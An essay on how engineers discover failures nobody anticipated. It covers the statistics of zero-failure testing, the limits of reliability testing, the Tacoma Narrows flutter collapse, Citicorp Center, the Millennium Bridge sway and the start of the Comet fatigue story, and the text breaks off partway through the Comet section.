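# Scientific understanding and empirical testing in finding unanticipated engineering failures

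## Theory, testing and experience in use as ways to find failures

An unanticipated engineering failure is one that the designers did not foresee, or foresaw and dismissed. Most engineering safety work deals with failures that somebody did foresee. Designers list a product's failure modes, the particular ways it can fail, such as a crack growing from the corner of a window. They judge how likely each one is and how much harm it would do, then strengthen a part, add a spare or accept the risk. This does little to protect against a failure mode that nobody listed. Unlisted failure modes have broken bridges and aircraft, injured people who took approved medicines, and surprised the builders of neural networks, the programs behind most current AI.

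What is most likely to reveal a failure mode that nobody has listed? Someone might predict it from an understanding of how the system behaves, or a deliberate test might provoke it. If neither happens, users encounter it.

### What each can reach

Here, a theory is an explanation of how a thing works that predicts what will happen in cases nobody has tried. An equation for the stress around a hole in a metal plate is a theory in this sense, because an engineer can apply it to a plate that has not been made yet. Theory lets one person check a hundred designs on paper before anyone builds the first. But a calculation holds only under its assumptions, and unanticipated failures often come from assumptions that nobody noticed making. Even mathematical proof has this limit. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) points out that a proof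 about a program applies to a formal description of the program and its surroundings, which may not match the real program and the conditions it runs in.

A test is a deliberate trial under chosen conditions, before or alongside use. The sociologists Marres and Stark, in *Put to the test*, define it as an "orchestrated attempt to reveal an entity's potentially unknown properties or capacities". A metal panel in a test rig responds to everything acting on it, including things the experimenter never thought about, so a test can surprise the people who run it in a way that their own calculations rarely do, but only under the conditions they chose. The tested range is the span of conditions for which there are observations, and any prediction beyond it is an extrapolation.

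Service experience is what people learn from real use, including near misses and accidents. Use exposes a design to every condition that actually occurs, in combinations that no test planner would think to try. But the failures that reveal a problem can also harm users. Downer, reviewing Carl Macrae's *Close Calls*, a study of airline safety, writes that commercial aeroplanes had 51 fatal accidents in 1929, about one for every million miles flown. The same rate today would mean more than 7,000 fatal crashes a year.

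The value of a test depends largely on how closely it resembles use. A representative test is one whose object and conditions match those in use in every respect that affects the failure. This is hard to ensure for an unanticipated failure, because knowing which respects matter requires some understanding of the failure, which nobody has yet. The makers of the Comet, the first jet airliner in service, ran their fatigue test on a section of fuselage that earlier overpressure trials had strengthened, and the section far outlasted the aircraft that carried passengers.

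Engineers use theory to extend test results to conditions they haven't tested. If a beam has held twenty tonnes, they trust it to hold ten, on the theory that less load means less stress. Littlewood and Strigini observed that such arguments require a system that behaves continuously and an identifiable stress. Software usually has neither. It fails on particular, non-obvious combinations of events, and it has no obvious equivalent of doubling the load.

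### The rule of three

Suppose that a product has gone through n trials without a single failure. How high could its failure rate still be? If each trial fails with probability p, and the trials are independent of one another, the chance that all n succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual convention is to look for the largest p that would still produce a clean record one time in twenty:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is very nearly −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p. So

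p ≈ 3/n

By the rule of three, if n independent trials produce no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. The approximation is good even for small samples. For 20 trials it gives 15%, while the exact bound is 14%.

If a product completes 3,000 trials without a failure, the bound is 3/3,000, so its failure rate could still be 1 in 1,000. A product with that failure rate has about a 5% chance of completing 3,000 trials without a failure, and about a 37% chance of completing 1,000.

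Doctors have used the rule for decades. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) took it from a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand and applied it to published series of keyhole operations on the appendix and gallbladder. None of the series reported a major blood vessel injury that led to death or the loss of a limb. The data were still compatible with such an injury in 4 of every 1,000 operations in one series, and in 120 of every 1,000 in another.

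People sometimes mistake an upper bound for a best guess. Medicines regulators have drug companies use the rule to assign a frequency to some side effects discovered only after sale, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that this can make a side effect look more common than it is. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* takes a Bayesian approach, which starts from a prior belief and revises it as data come in. It argues that a deliberately cautious bound can backfire when it is used in a later decision, and that it is better to state what one already knows about the event and reason from there. That seems right when there is relevant knowledge to state, but there is very little for a failure mode that nobody has imagined, so the crude bound is then hard to improve on.

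The derivation depends on two unstated conditions. One is that somebody would have recognised a failure, because a failure that nobody notices is recorded as a success. For medical trials that report no harm, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thoroughly the investigators looked, how many patients they studied and for how long.

The other condition, that the trials be a fair sample of real service conditions, matters more for unanticipated failures. The p in the formula is the failure rate under the mix of conditions in the test. Suppose a condition that occurs in 1 of every 100 uses never comes up in testing, and the product always fails in it. The true failure rate is then at least 1 in 100, but even a million trials without a failure would not reveal it. Littlewood and Strigini stated the same requirement for software: test inputs must be statistically representative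 of the inputs in operation. They added that one program can have quite different reliability for different users, and that nobody knew how to convert a reliability figure from one setting to another.

### Why testing cannot prove very high reliability

The rule applies to hours as well as to trials. If failures arrive at a constant rate of λ per hour, the chance of none in t hours is e^(−λt), and setting this to 0.05 gives λ ≈ 3/t. The best-known target in civil aviation is fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Showing by test that a system meets this target would take about 3 billion failure-free hours, or some 340,000 years. Testing a thousand copies at once would still take 340 years.

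Littlewood and Strigini gave a reason to take the target seriously. If a critical system fails once in a billion hours, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a one in ten chance of suffering that failure during a 30-year life, and each aircraft has many such systems. Their figures imply that the whole fleet flies roughly 100 million hours in that time, so even a failure-free record over the fleet's entire life would supply only a thirtieth of the evidence needed to show that the target had been met.

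Butler and Finelli of NASA reached the same conclusion for software in 1993. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, they considered life testing, in which testers run copies of a system under actual operating conditions and record when they fail. For a target failure probability of one in a billion over a ten-hour mission, which is ten times stricter per hour than the aviation figure, they calculated that the expected wait for one failure would be about 1.14 million years with one copy on test and 114 years with 10,000 copies. They remarked that budgets for such expensive systems rarely allow more than ten copies.

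Butler and Finelli then considered ways around this arithmetic. One was to measure how a program improves as programmers repair its bugs, then project the trend forward. They tried this on data from six experimental programs. In one, the chance of failure per input fell from 0.98 after the first repair to below 0.001 after the sixth. The target for a system taking ten inputs a second was about 3 failures in a million billion inputs. Even if the trend held, finding the last bug that had to be fixed to reach that target would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years, depending on the program. Faster testing makes the task practical for some slow systems. A system that receives one input a day needs only about 16 months of testing at a tenth of a second per test. Flight controls take ten inputs a second or more, and that rate can't be lowered to make testing practical.

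Redundancy looked more promising, but its benefit depends on how often separate versions of a program fail together. When separate teams write three versions and the system goes with the majority, two versions must fail together to cause harm, which is extremely rare if their failures are independent. Knight and Leveson tested 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found far more joint failures than would be expected if failures were independent, apparently because programmers make mistakes on the same hard cases. Butler and Finelli showed how easily a tester could miss this. If each version fails once in 100,000 hours, two independent versions would fail together around once in 10 billion hours. If the true rate is once in 10 million hours, a hundred years of testing will most likely show no joint failures, and the tester will accept an estimate that is wrong by a factor of about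 a thousand.

Littlewood and Strigini used Bayesian reasoning to show that an observer who starts with no opinion about a program, and watches it run for t hours without failing, should give even odds that it will run for another t hours. A billion hours without failure would therefore give even odds of a billion more. Someone who can test for only 1,000 hours but wants the same assurance about a million would need nearly all of that confidence before the test begins. They also considered whether it could come from the methods used to produce the program, and calculated that a method with ten successes in ten projects still has about a one in twelve chance of falling short on the eleventh. Proofs, redundancy and a good track record each add some confidence, but Littlewood and Strigini judged the total to be well short of the target.

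In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) looked back on their work after two decades and found its basic message still valid, with some changes. Cheap computing had made very long simulated tests possible, but such tests leave doubt about whether the simulation is faithful and whether the procedure that marks each answer right or wrong can be trusted. They also rejected the fixed numerical limit that others had read into their work, because the limit depends on the system and on what evidence its builders can collect.

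Testing can still find many failures. A failure that occurs once in 100 trials has a 95% chance of appearing within 300, provided the test includes the conditions that cause it. A harm that affects one user in 10,000 has only about a one in four chance of appearing in a trial of 3,000 people, but it will affect about a hundred people among a million users. Rare failure modes therefore tend to be discovered in service, even when the testers did their work properly.

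### Four questions for each case

Bridges, medicines and computer programs fail in ways that have little in common physically. Four questions make the histories comparable:

1. What gave the first signal: theory, a test or service experience?
2. Did a relevant theory already exist somewhere, perhaps in another field?
3. What did people need in order to interpret the signal?
4. Did anyone act on it?

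The first signal is the earliest recorded evidence of the failure mode, whether or not anyone understood it at the time. This definition separates having evidence from understanding it, which can come years later. Asking whether relevant theory existed elsewhere is also useful, because a failure that no existing science could have predicted calls for a different remedy from one that a nearby specialist would have recognised.

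The sociologist Barry Turner studied a series of disasters in the 1970s and found that unheeded warnings had preceded them all. Downer (2010), in *Anatomy of a Disaster*, objects that for some accidents the warnings stand out only in hindsight. He is referring to what Charles Perrow called "normal accidents", which arise when small faults interact in a complex system. (Downer's own term, "epistemic accident", covers accidents that come from a well-founded engineering belief that proves false.) Before a normal accident, the faults that will cause it look just like countless harmless ones. Anyone who finds an unheeded warning therefore also has to ask how many similar warnings the same people had received that came to nothing.

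### The selection problem

Disasters lead to published inquiries, but a flaw that an engineer catches during design leaves at most a corrected drawing, and one found in a routine test leaves an entry in a company's files. A count of how flaws were revealed that draws only on famous accidents therefore excludes most of the successes of theory and testing.

Accident reports can greatly understate how many flaws theory and testing find. Suppose a new design has 100 flaws. Calculation removes 80, testing removes 15, and the remaining five cause accidents in service. A historian who had only the accident reports would conclude that service experience revealed every known flaw and that none were found by calculation or testing.

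Data on how many failure modes each approach finds are scarce. Littlewood and Strigini complained in 2011 that nobody was collecting evidence on how often a "proved" property of a program later turned out to be false, and they mentioned commercial incentives for secrecy. Without such records, we cannot estimate each approach's share from a tally of well-known cases. The cases are better evidence on the narrower question of how a failure mode got past the designers' calculations and tests, and what it then took for somebody to recognise it.

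## Tacoma Narrows and later surprises in structures, 1930s–2000

The Tacoma Narrows Bridge, a suspension bridge in Washington State, opened on 1 July 1940 and collapsed on 7 November in a wind of about 42 miles per hour. Its designers had correctly calculated that it could withstand the steady push of a 120-mile-per-hour wind. But the wind made the deck twist back and forth by increasing amounts, and the theory behind the design did not cover that kind of motion.

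### Deflection theory and what it left out

The deck of a suspension bridge hangs from its main cables. The cables alone would change shape under every passing lorry, so builders run stiffening girders or trusses along the deck. Early methods of calculating the stiffening needed assumed that the cables kept their shape under load. Deflection theory, which came from Austrian engineers, dropped that assumption. The weight of the deck keeps the cables taut, and a taut cable resists being pulled out of line, so a heavy bridge gets much of its stiffness from its own weight.

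A simplified form of the theory relates a steady load p on each foot of deck to the distance w by which the deck sinks at a point x along its length:

EI d⁴w/dx⁴ − H d²w/dx² = p

Here EI is the bending stiffness of the girders and H is the tension in the cables. This version ignores the extra tension that the load adds. If the load bends the deck into waves of length L, the girders resist in proportion to EI/L⁴ and the cables in proportion to H/L². Doubling L cuts the girders' contribution to a sixteenth, but the cables' only to a quarter. On a long span the girders therefore seem to add very little stiffness, and a designer can justify making them much shallower.

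Designers used deflection theory successfully on the Manhattan and Bronx-Whitestone bridges in New York. At Tacoma, the state engineer Clark Eldridge had proposed trusses 25 feet deep, at a cost of $11 million. Leon Moisseiff, a consultant on the Golden Gate Bridge, replaced them with solid plate girders 8 feet deep. That cut the cost to $6.4 million according to STRUCTURE magazine, or $8 million according to APS News' *November 7, 1940* (2016). The main span was 2,800 feet long, 72 times the width of the 39-foot deck and 350 times the depth of the girders. The ratio of span to depth was more than twice the Golden Gate's. The engineer Frank Griggs, in STRUCTURE magazine (2022), judges that Moisseiff had stretched the theory far beyond anything he or anyone else had tried.

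Nothing in the equation changes with time, and p does not depend on the deck's motion. An engineer could use the equation to calculate the sag under a queue of lorries, but not to predict whether the deck would start to oscillate. Moisseiff and his colleague Frederick Lienhard did consider the wind. According to APS News, they argued that wind would push the deck only sideways, and that the cables were stiff enough to absorb much of that push.

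### What older bridges and aircraft had already shown

Wind had wrecked suspension bridges before. Gazzola (2013), in *Nonlinearity in oscillating bridges*, cites a list of ten that collapsed or suffered major damage in windstorms between 1818 and 1889. Storms broke the Brighton Chain Pier in 1833 and again in 1836, when an eyewitness sketched its deck undulating. After a hurricane wrecked the Menai Straits Bridge in 1839, an observer named Provis reported that the wave in the deck had run obliquely, not straight along the bridge as people had expected. In an oblique wave, the two edges of the deck rise and fall at different times, so the deck was twisting as well as bending.

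Nineteenth-century builders responded by making bridges heavier and stiffer. John Roebling designed the Brooklyn Bridge, which opened in 1883, to be stable in wind. But by the 1930s, according to the Washington State Department of Transportation's *Tacoma Narrows Bridge history*, the best designers blamed the old failures on heavy traffic and poor workmanship. The last major failure, at Niagara-Clifton in 1889, had happened about half a century earlier. J. K. Finch, a professor of civil engineering at Columbia University, reviewed the record four months after the Tacoma Narrows Bridge collapsed. He wrote that the bridge's motions seemed new and strange to modern engineers, but "they had simply been forgotten".

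Aeronautical engineers, meanwhile, had been studying a related problem, flutter, for two decades. Flutter is an oscillation in which a structure's movement changes the forces that the passing air exerts on it, and those forces drive it further. *Observations on Low-Speed Aeroelasticity* (Scanlan, 2002) traces the subject from the wings, tails and bracing wires of First World War aircraft to the work of Theodore Theodorsen, who published a full mathematical treatment for thin wings in 1935. J. P. Den Hartog had applied similar ideas to power lines in 1932, explaining why lines coated in sleet can "gallop" in a steady wind.

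A bridge designer who had consulted an aeronautical engineer in 1938 would probably not have got a reliable figure for the dangerous wind speed. Theodorsen's equations assume that air flows smoothly around a slim wing. The Tacoma deck had an H-shaped cross-section, with a solid girder along each edge, and the air broke away from the leading girder in swirls. In Scanlan's view, Friedrich Bleich clearly misapplied Theodorsen's theory when he used it to analyze the collapse in 1948. Still, the designer would have learned that a steady wind can make a flexible structure oscillate, and that wind-tunnel models were a way to check. That would have been enough to prompt the tests that others began only when the bridge was already moving.

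### From construction to collapse

The deck began to heave up and down before it was finished, and the workers called the bridge Galloping Gertie. Drivers sometimes saw the cars ahead almost disappear from view. Wind speed was a poor predictor of the motion. Observers recorded oscillations of 48 inches in a wind of only 3 to 4 miles per hour, yet the deck sometimes stayed still in winds of up to 35 miles per hour.

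Engineers tried several remedies. They tied the girders to 50-ton concrete blocks, but the tie-down cables soon snapped. They also ran inclined stays from the main cables to the middle of the deck and fitted hydraulic dampers, but neither helped much. The Washington Toll Bridge Authority also brought in F. B. Farquharson, an engineering professor at the University of Washington, to study models of the bridge in a wind tunnel.

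Farquharson's models occasionally twisted, which the real bridge had not yet done. According to APS News, he later told reporters that he and his colleagues had said at the time that if the real bridge ever moved like that, "it would be the end of the bridge". So the first sign of the failure mode that destroyed the bridge came from a test. The bridge's visible heaving was a different mode, and the official investigators later found no evidence that it had damaged the structure. The heaving may even have been misleading, because for months people saw the bridge move alarmingly and come to no harm.

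In early November the authority acted on the tests by approving Farquharson's proposal to fit curved deflectors that would streamline the girders, but the bridge fell before anyone could install them. The deflectors might not have helped. The investigators found inconclusive evidence on whether streamlining would reduce the heaving, and some evidence that it would have made the twisting worse.

On the morning of 7 November the deck was rising and falling at about 37 cycles per minute, with a total movement of about 3 feet. At about ten o'clock the motion changed almost instantly. Kenneth Arkin, the chairman of the bridge authority, was measuring the oscillation with a surveyor's instrument when his targets at mid-span disappeared from view. The two halves of the main span were now rocking in opposite directions at 12 to 14 cycles per minute, and the roadway tilted by as much as 45 degrees.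 By about ten past eleven most of the main span had dropped into Puget Sound, and the only death was a dog in an abandoned car.

### Negative damping

The essentials of flutter fit into the equation for an ordinary damped oscillator, and MIT OpenCourseWare's *The Tacoma Narrows Bridge* works through them for this deck. Let θ be the angle by which a section of deck tilts from level. Then

d²θ/dt² + b dθ/dt + ω²θ = F

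The term with b is the damping, the friction inside the structure that drains energy from any motion. The term with ω² is the springiness that pulls the deck back to level, and F is the twisting effect of the wind. (All the terms are divided by the deck's inertia.)

In a steady wind F still varies, because the air meets the deck at a different angle and speed as the deck moves. To a reasonable approximation it has one part proportional to the tilt and another proportional to how fast the tilt is changing:

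F = a₀θ + a₁ dθ/dt

The first part slightly alters the frequency, and we can ignore it. Moving the second to the left-hand side gives

d²θ/dt² + (b − a₁) dθ/dt + ω²θ = 0

Like damping, a force in phase with velocity changes the energy of the motion, but it can add energy as well as remove it. Multiplying the equation by dθ/dt shows that the energy of the oscillation changes at a rate of −(b − a₁)(dθ/dt)². The squared term can't be negative, so the sign of b − a₁ determines whether the oscillation gains or loses energy.

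In a light wind a₁ is negative, and the air helps to calm the deck. As the wind strengthens, a₁ rises through zero and begins to cancel the structural damping. Beyond a critical speed a₁ exceeds b, and the deck gains energy from every swing. The solution is then

θ = A e^(kt) cos(ωt − φ), with k = (a₁ − b)/2

when the net damping is small, and the swings grow exponentially. To take a made-up value, suppose that k is 0.01 per second. The swings would double in size every 69 seconds, or about 14 cycles of the deck's 5-second twist. A tilt of a twentieth of a degree would reach 45 degrees in under 12 minutes if nothing stopped it.

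Musicians rely on the same effect. Green and Unruh (2006) point out in *The failure of the Tacoma Bridge* that a violinist draws the bow at a steady speed, and the string vibrates because friction from the rosined bow adds energy to any motion that has already started.

Green and Unruh describe Allan Larsen's proposal, based on computer simulations, that the force in phase with velocity comes from vortices drifting across the deck. Each time the deck passes through level, a vortex forms behind the leading girder, on the side towards which that edge is moving. The pressure inside the vortex is low, so it pulls the edge further in the same direction. The vortex then drifts across the deck at about a quarter of the wind speed. If it crosses in less than one full cycle of the twist, it adds more energy than it removes. In slower winds it stays on the deck for too long and opposes the motion.

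To cross 39 feet in 5 seconds, the vortex must move at 7.8 feet per second, which requires a critical wind speed of about 31 feet per second, or 21 miles per hour. The bridge had met stronger winds many times without twisting, including gales of 50 miles per hour in October, so something must have been restraining the twist. The investigators thought it reasonably certain that the first part to fail was a band clamped to the north cable at mid-span. The band anchored ties that limited how far the cable and deck could move relative to each other. When it slipped, that restraint was lost on one side, in a wind already well above the critical speed.

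This account fits the evidence fairly well, but not everyone accepts it. Green and Unruh found that Larsen's model matched wind-tunnel measurements near the critical speed but not in stronger winds, and they corrected it by changing how the vortex grows. Arioli and Gazzola (2015), in *Torsional instability in suspension bridges*, argue that the sudden switch to twisting was purely structural. In their simulations, small vertical waves in the deck are harmless, but large ones can abruptly transfer their energy into twisting, even without wind. They estimate that this happens at an amplitude of about 4 metres, which they say matches what people saw on the day. That is hard to reconcile with Farquharson's record of a 3-foot total movement just before the switch. Arioli and Gazzola's survey of earlier explanations does show that the question of the trigger is still unsettled, decades after engineers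 learned how to avoid the failure.

### Why resonance is the wrong explanation

Generations of physics students learned that resonance destroyed the Tacoma Narrows Bridge. In resonance, an outside force repeats at its own frequency, and the structure responds strongly only when that frequency matches one of its natural frequencies. Steady wind doesn't repeat like this, so the explanation usually adds that a blunt object in wind sheds vortices alternately from its two sides at regular intervals, which could supply a periodic force.

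K. Yusuf Billah and Robert Scanlan refuted this argument in 1991. A blunt object sheds vortices at a frequency of about SU/d, where U is the wind speed, d is the height of the object facing the wind, and S is a constant that depends on its shape. STRUCTURE magazine uses 0.11 for S, which gives 0.85 cycles per second for an 8-foot girder in a wind of 42 miles per hour (62 feet per second). Writers usually round this to 1. The deck was twisting at about 0.2 cycles per second, and the wind would have had to drop to about 10 miles per hour for the vortices to match that frequency.

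The two explanations also predict different behaviour as the wind rises. A resonant response peaks at one wind speed and fades on either side of it, whereas flutter gets worse the harder the wind blows. According to AIP's *The Tacoma Narrows Bridge Collapse*, the physics teacher Bernard Feldman found no resonance peak when he compared the amplitude of the twisting motion with wind speed. Vortex shedding may well have caused the earlier heaving, though. Such oscillation tends to limit itself, which would help to explain why the deck could move a lot in a light breeze and then lie still in a stronger wind.

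The resonance explanation lasted partly because of footage of the collapse that Franklin Miller distributed to schools in 1962, in which one caption gave "resonance vibration" as the cause. *A theoretical approach to the interaction between buckling and resonance instabilities* (2008) quotes the official report of 1941, which had already called it "very improbable" that resonance with alternating vortices was important in such bridges.

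### The 1941 report and the research that followed

Three engineers wrote that report: Othmar Ammann, who designed large suspension bridges; Theodore von Kármán, an aerodynamicist; and Glenn Woodruff. They submitted *The Failure of the Tacoma Narrows Bridge* (Ammann, von Karman and Woodruff, 1941) to the Federal Works Agency less than five months after the collapse. They found that the bridge was well designed and built to resist static forces, including wind, but that the usual criteria for stiffness against static forces do not necessarily apply to dynamic ones. The underlying fault was that the bridge was extremely flexible and could absorb little energy.

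One of their conclusions, reprinted in STRUCTURE magazine, helps explain why nobody foresaw the failure. Engineers had known that wind could destroy light, short suspension bridges, but had not realised that the same forces would affect a structure as large as this one. They had therefore dismissed a known failure mode on the assumption that size gave protection, but Moisseiff's slender deck had taken much of that protection away.

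The most important measurement in the report came from Dunn, a Caltech professor. He mounted a model of a short section of the deck in a wind tunnel, let it twist, and recorded how the damping changed as the air speed rose. Above a critical speed, the damping became negative. The test required no theory of vortices and could have been done before construction.

Moisseiff admitted that he was "completely at a loss" to explain the failure, and he designed no more bridges before his death three years later. The replacement bridge, which opened in 1950, had trusses 33 feet deep and open gratings in the roadway to let the wind through.

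A general method for predicting flutter in bridges took much longer. Research was active through the 1940s and then, according to *Modern approaches to solution of the wind problems of long span bridges*, lapsed for about a dozen years. Scanlan and his students began by imitating the aircraft theory and found that they could not calculate the forces on a blunt deck from first principles. In 1971 he and John Tomko published a compromise that keeps the form of the aircraft equations but takes their coefficients from experiments. Researchers move a model of a deck section in a wind tunnel and measure how the forces vary with its displacement and velocity. The coefficients, called flutter derivatives, include a scaled version of a₁ in the equation above. Engineers then use the equations to predict how the whole bridge will behave. For the Akashi-Kaikyo Bridge in Japan, predictions by two separate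 groups came within 10% of the response of a 1:100 model of the full span.

Neither theory nor testing would have done this alone. Engineers still need tests to determine the forces reliably, and they need the equations to apply results from a short section to a mile of bridge. In his last paper, Scanlan raised a weakness in the tests. The pattern of flow around an object depends partly on the Reynolds number, a measure that combines the object's size, the speed of the air and the air's viscosity. For a small model in a slow wind tunnel, this number can be several powers of ten too low. Engineers usually assume that this makes no difference for a deck with sharp edges, but Scanlan called the assumption mostly unverified. If he was right, nobody can be certain that the tests represent the behavior of a full-size bridge.

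Still, the record since 1940 is good. Scanlan knew of no comparable wind disaster in the six decades after Tacoma, and WSDOT reports that the United States requires wind-tunnel analysis for every bridge built with federal funds. Testers also found problems in existing bridges. Section models of the Golden Gate Bridge twisted strongly in the wind tunnel in the 1950s, and the bridge's owners added bracing under the deck in about 1955.

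### Citicorp Center, 1978

Wind was also the concern at Citicorp Center, a 59-storey tower in New York, but there the warning came from a calculation. The tower stands on tall columns at the middle of each side rather than at the corners. In 1978, the year after it opened, its structural engineer, William LeMessurier, reviewed the design for diagonal winds, which load two faces at once. He calculated that these winds would put more force on some of the diagonal braces than the design had allowed for. He had also learned that the builders had bolted joints he had expected them to weld. These two findings persuaded him that a severe storm could bring the tower down. Welders worked at night for weeks to strengthen the joints, and the public heard nothing about it until 1995.

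Decades later, researchers at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) reanalysed the wind loads with modern methods and found diagonal winds less threatening than LeMessurier had feared, so it is uncertain whether the repairs were necessary. The Tacoma collapse, by contrast, left no doubt that the bridge was unsafe. When people act on a warning from theory, they usually can't see whether the failure would have happened, and later researchers can only check the warning with better theory and better tests. LeMessurier's decision still looks right given what he knew, since a false alarm would have meant some unnecessary welding, while ignoring a true one might have let a skyscraper fall on a city. If the secret had been kept, the case would also be missing from any history of how engineers find flaws, which is another example of the selection problem.

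### The Millennium Bridge, 2000

London's Millennium Bridge, a slender footbridge across the Thames, began to sway from side to side on its opening day in June 2000 as more people walked onto it. The authorities closed it within days. Nobody was hurt, and the structure did not break.

People push slightly sideways with each step, left and then right. In a crowd stepping at random, these pushes largely cancel. But if the deck moves, walkers adjust their gait to keep their balance, and those adjustments can push the deck in the direction it is already moving. The equation for the Tacoma deck also covers this case. Suppose each walker pushes in the direction of motion with an average force of κ times the deck's speed, and the bridge's own damping resists with a force of c times that speed. With N people on the bridge, the net damping is c − Nκ, which turns negative once N exceeds c/κ. The bridge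 should be calm below that number and start to sway when a few more people step on.

According to *Low Dimensional Description of Pedestrian-Induced Oscillation of the Millennium Bridge* (2008), oscillations did not develop in the builder's tests until the number of pedestrians passed a critical value. A trial with a small group would therefore have found nothing. Even a long series of such trials would have given little evidence of how a full bridge would behave, because half the critical number of walkers does not produce half the sway.

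*Foot force models of crowd dynamics on a wobbly bridge* (Belykh, Jeter and Belykh, 2016) notes that the interaction between pedestrians and the bridge was not yet fully understood. The popular explanation is that pedestrians fall into step with the bridge and so with one another, but the paper describes the synchrony as imperfect, with people repeatedly falling into and out of phase with the deck. It also lists other bridges that have moved under pedestrians, including the Solférino Bridge in Paris, the Clifton Suspension Bridge in Bristol and a walkway at Singapore's Changi airport.

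Before 2000, engineers had described sideways sway under crowds in a few papers, including a 1993 study of a congested footbridge in Japan. But designers focused on the vertical forces from footsteps, a danger familiar since 1831, when soldiers marching in step broke the Broughton Suspension Bridge and the British Army told its troops to break step on bridges. Green and Unruh took the episode as evidence that engineers had still not absorbed the importance of studying dynamics. That seems too harsh, since by 2000 engineers routinely studied how wind moves large bridges, though they had not recognised the same instability when the energy came from people's feet.

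### Do major bridges fail every 30 years?

In 1977 the British engineers Paul Sibly and Alastair Walker pointed out that major bridge failures had occurred about 30 years apart. Discover lists their cases as the Dee Bridge in 1847, the Tay in 1879, Quebec in 1907, Tacoma Narrows in 1940 and the West Gate in Melbourne in 1970, which gives gaps of 32, 28, 33 and 30 years. Henry Petroski, an American engineer who wrote widely about failure, offered a psychological explanation. When a type of bridge is new, its designers are cautious. As it succeeds, their successors build it longer and lighter, forget the reasons for the early precautions, and eventually go beyond what their theory covers. Thirty years is roughly the time it takes one generation of engineers to replace another.

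The gaps between the collapses are too regular to be a coincidence, so either there is a real cycle or the choice of cases produced the pattern. If the first and last collapses are fixed at 1847 and 1970 and the other three fall at random in between, the chance that all four gaps will lie between 28 and 33 years is only about 1 in 4,000.

The cycle depends on the choice of cases. Sibly set out to study failures in four types of large metal bridge due to what he called "the extrapolation of existing design or construction procedures to fit new situations", as Petroski quotes him in American Scientist. Other well-known bridge failures in the histories above do not fit the cycle: Brighton in 1833 and 1836, Menai in 1839, the Wheeling Suspension Bridge in 1854 and Niagara-Clifton in 1889. The Silver Bridge, on the border of Ohio and West Virginia, collapsed in 1967 and killed 46 people. The safety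 board, quoted in US Deadly Events' *Silver Bridge Collapse*, blamed forms of corrosion cracking not known to occur in such conditions when the bridge was designed in 1927. With these six failures added, the gaps range from 3 to 33 years and the cycle disappears.

There are reasons to leave out some of these failures. The Silver Bridge, for instance, failed because a material behaved unexpectedly, not because its designers had extended a successful design too far. But these choices are judgments, and someone who already has a 30-year cycle in mind can easily make them in its favour.

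A better test of the pattern is whether it predicted anything. In 1993 Petroski forecast that the next failure would come in about 2000 and would involve a major cable-stayed bridge, a type in which straight cables run directly from the towers to the deck. The Geophysical Institute's *Bridge into Troubled Waters* reported the forecast and described Alaska's own cable-stayed bridge, at Sitka, as almost certainly safe. Instead, the Millennium Bridge, a footbridge, swayed in 2000 but did not fall. Petroski's *Past and Future Failures* (American Scientist, 2004) presented footbridges as the latest case in the cycle. When a road bridge in Minneapolis collapsed in 2007, he told Discover that this "might still be in the range". The prediction is hard to prove wrong if a cable-stayed collapse, a swaying footbridge and a road bridge collapse seven years late would all fulfil it.

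The 30-year interval has little support and is a poor basis for planning inspections. The explanation behind it is more credible. Tacoma Narrows fits it closely, because the designers pushed a successful theory into a new range and had lost touch with the failures that had made earlier builders cautious. How long that takes presumably depends on how fast designs change and how well each generation keeps its records, and there is no reason to expect either to follow a 30-year timetable.

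## The Comet and metal fatigue, 1946–1956

The de Havilland Comet, the first jet airliner, began carrying passengers on 2 May 1952. In early 1954 two Comets broke up in the air within three months of each other, killing all 56 people on board. De Havilland's engineers knew about metal fatigue, which destroyed at least one of the Comets, but they believed their tests had ruled it out. This differed from the failure of the Tacoma Narrows Bridge, where the theory behind the design had left out the kind of motion that destroyed it.

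A Court of Inquiry under Lord Cohen, with three technical assessors, examined that belief. The Ministry of Transport and Civil Aviation's *Report of the Court of Inquiry into the Accidents to Comet G-ALYP* (1955) describes the firm's reasoning and tests in enough detail to show where they went wrong.

### Fatigue and stress concentration

Metal fatigue is failure under a repeated load much smaller than the steady load the metal could support. A small crack starts at a weak point and grows a little with each loading, until the remaining metal can't carry the load and suddenly breaks. The higher the stress (the force per unit area), the fewer loadings this takes. Steel can withstand a low enough stress indefinitely, but aluminium alloys generally can't. By 1954 engineers had studied fatigue for about a century and knew that structures built to the same drawings could fail after very different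 numbers of loadings. The Court expected that, at high stress, the strongest would last at least nine times as long as the weakest.

An airliner's cabin goes through one large loading per flight, because the air outside thins as the aircraft climbs while the air inside stays at a comfortable pressure. In a plain cylinder this produces a stress around the circumference of

σ = pr/t

where p is the difference between the inside and outside pressures, r is the radius and t is the thickness of the skin. The Comet's radius was 61.5 inches and the skin around its windows was 0.036 inches thick. At its working pressure difference of 8.25 pounds per square inch (psi), the formula gives about 14,100 psi. Withey (2019), in *The Real Story of the Comet Disasters*, puts the measured level at only about 10,000 psi, possibly because the frames and lengthwise stiffeners carried part of the load.

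A window removes metal that would have carried some of this stress, so the metal beside it carries more. Engineers call this local rise a stress concentration. A round hole in a wide sheet pulled in one direction triples the stress at its edge. Around a rectangular opening, the stress peaks at the corners, and tighter corners produce higher peaks. A rivet hole near a corner multiplies this already raised stress.

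### The belief about twice the working pressure

De Havilland began designing the Comet in September 1946. To carry a useful load over a useful distance, a jet had to cruise above 35,000 feet, about twice as high as other airliners, and have a very light structure. The working pressure difference between the cabin and the outside air was about 50% greater than in other airliners of the time. The designers knew they were going beyond previous experience, so they decided to test every part of the cabin structure thoroughly.

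British airworthiness rules, drawn up by the Air Registration Board, required a cabin to withstand 1⅓P without permanent deformation and 2P without breaking. De Havilland designed for 2½P and tested to 2P, partly to guard against a window or door giving way. The firm also believed, as the Board did, that a cabin that survived 2P undamaged would not fail by fatigue at P.

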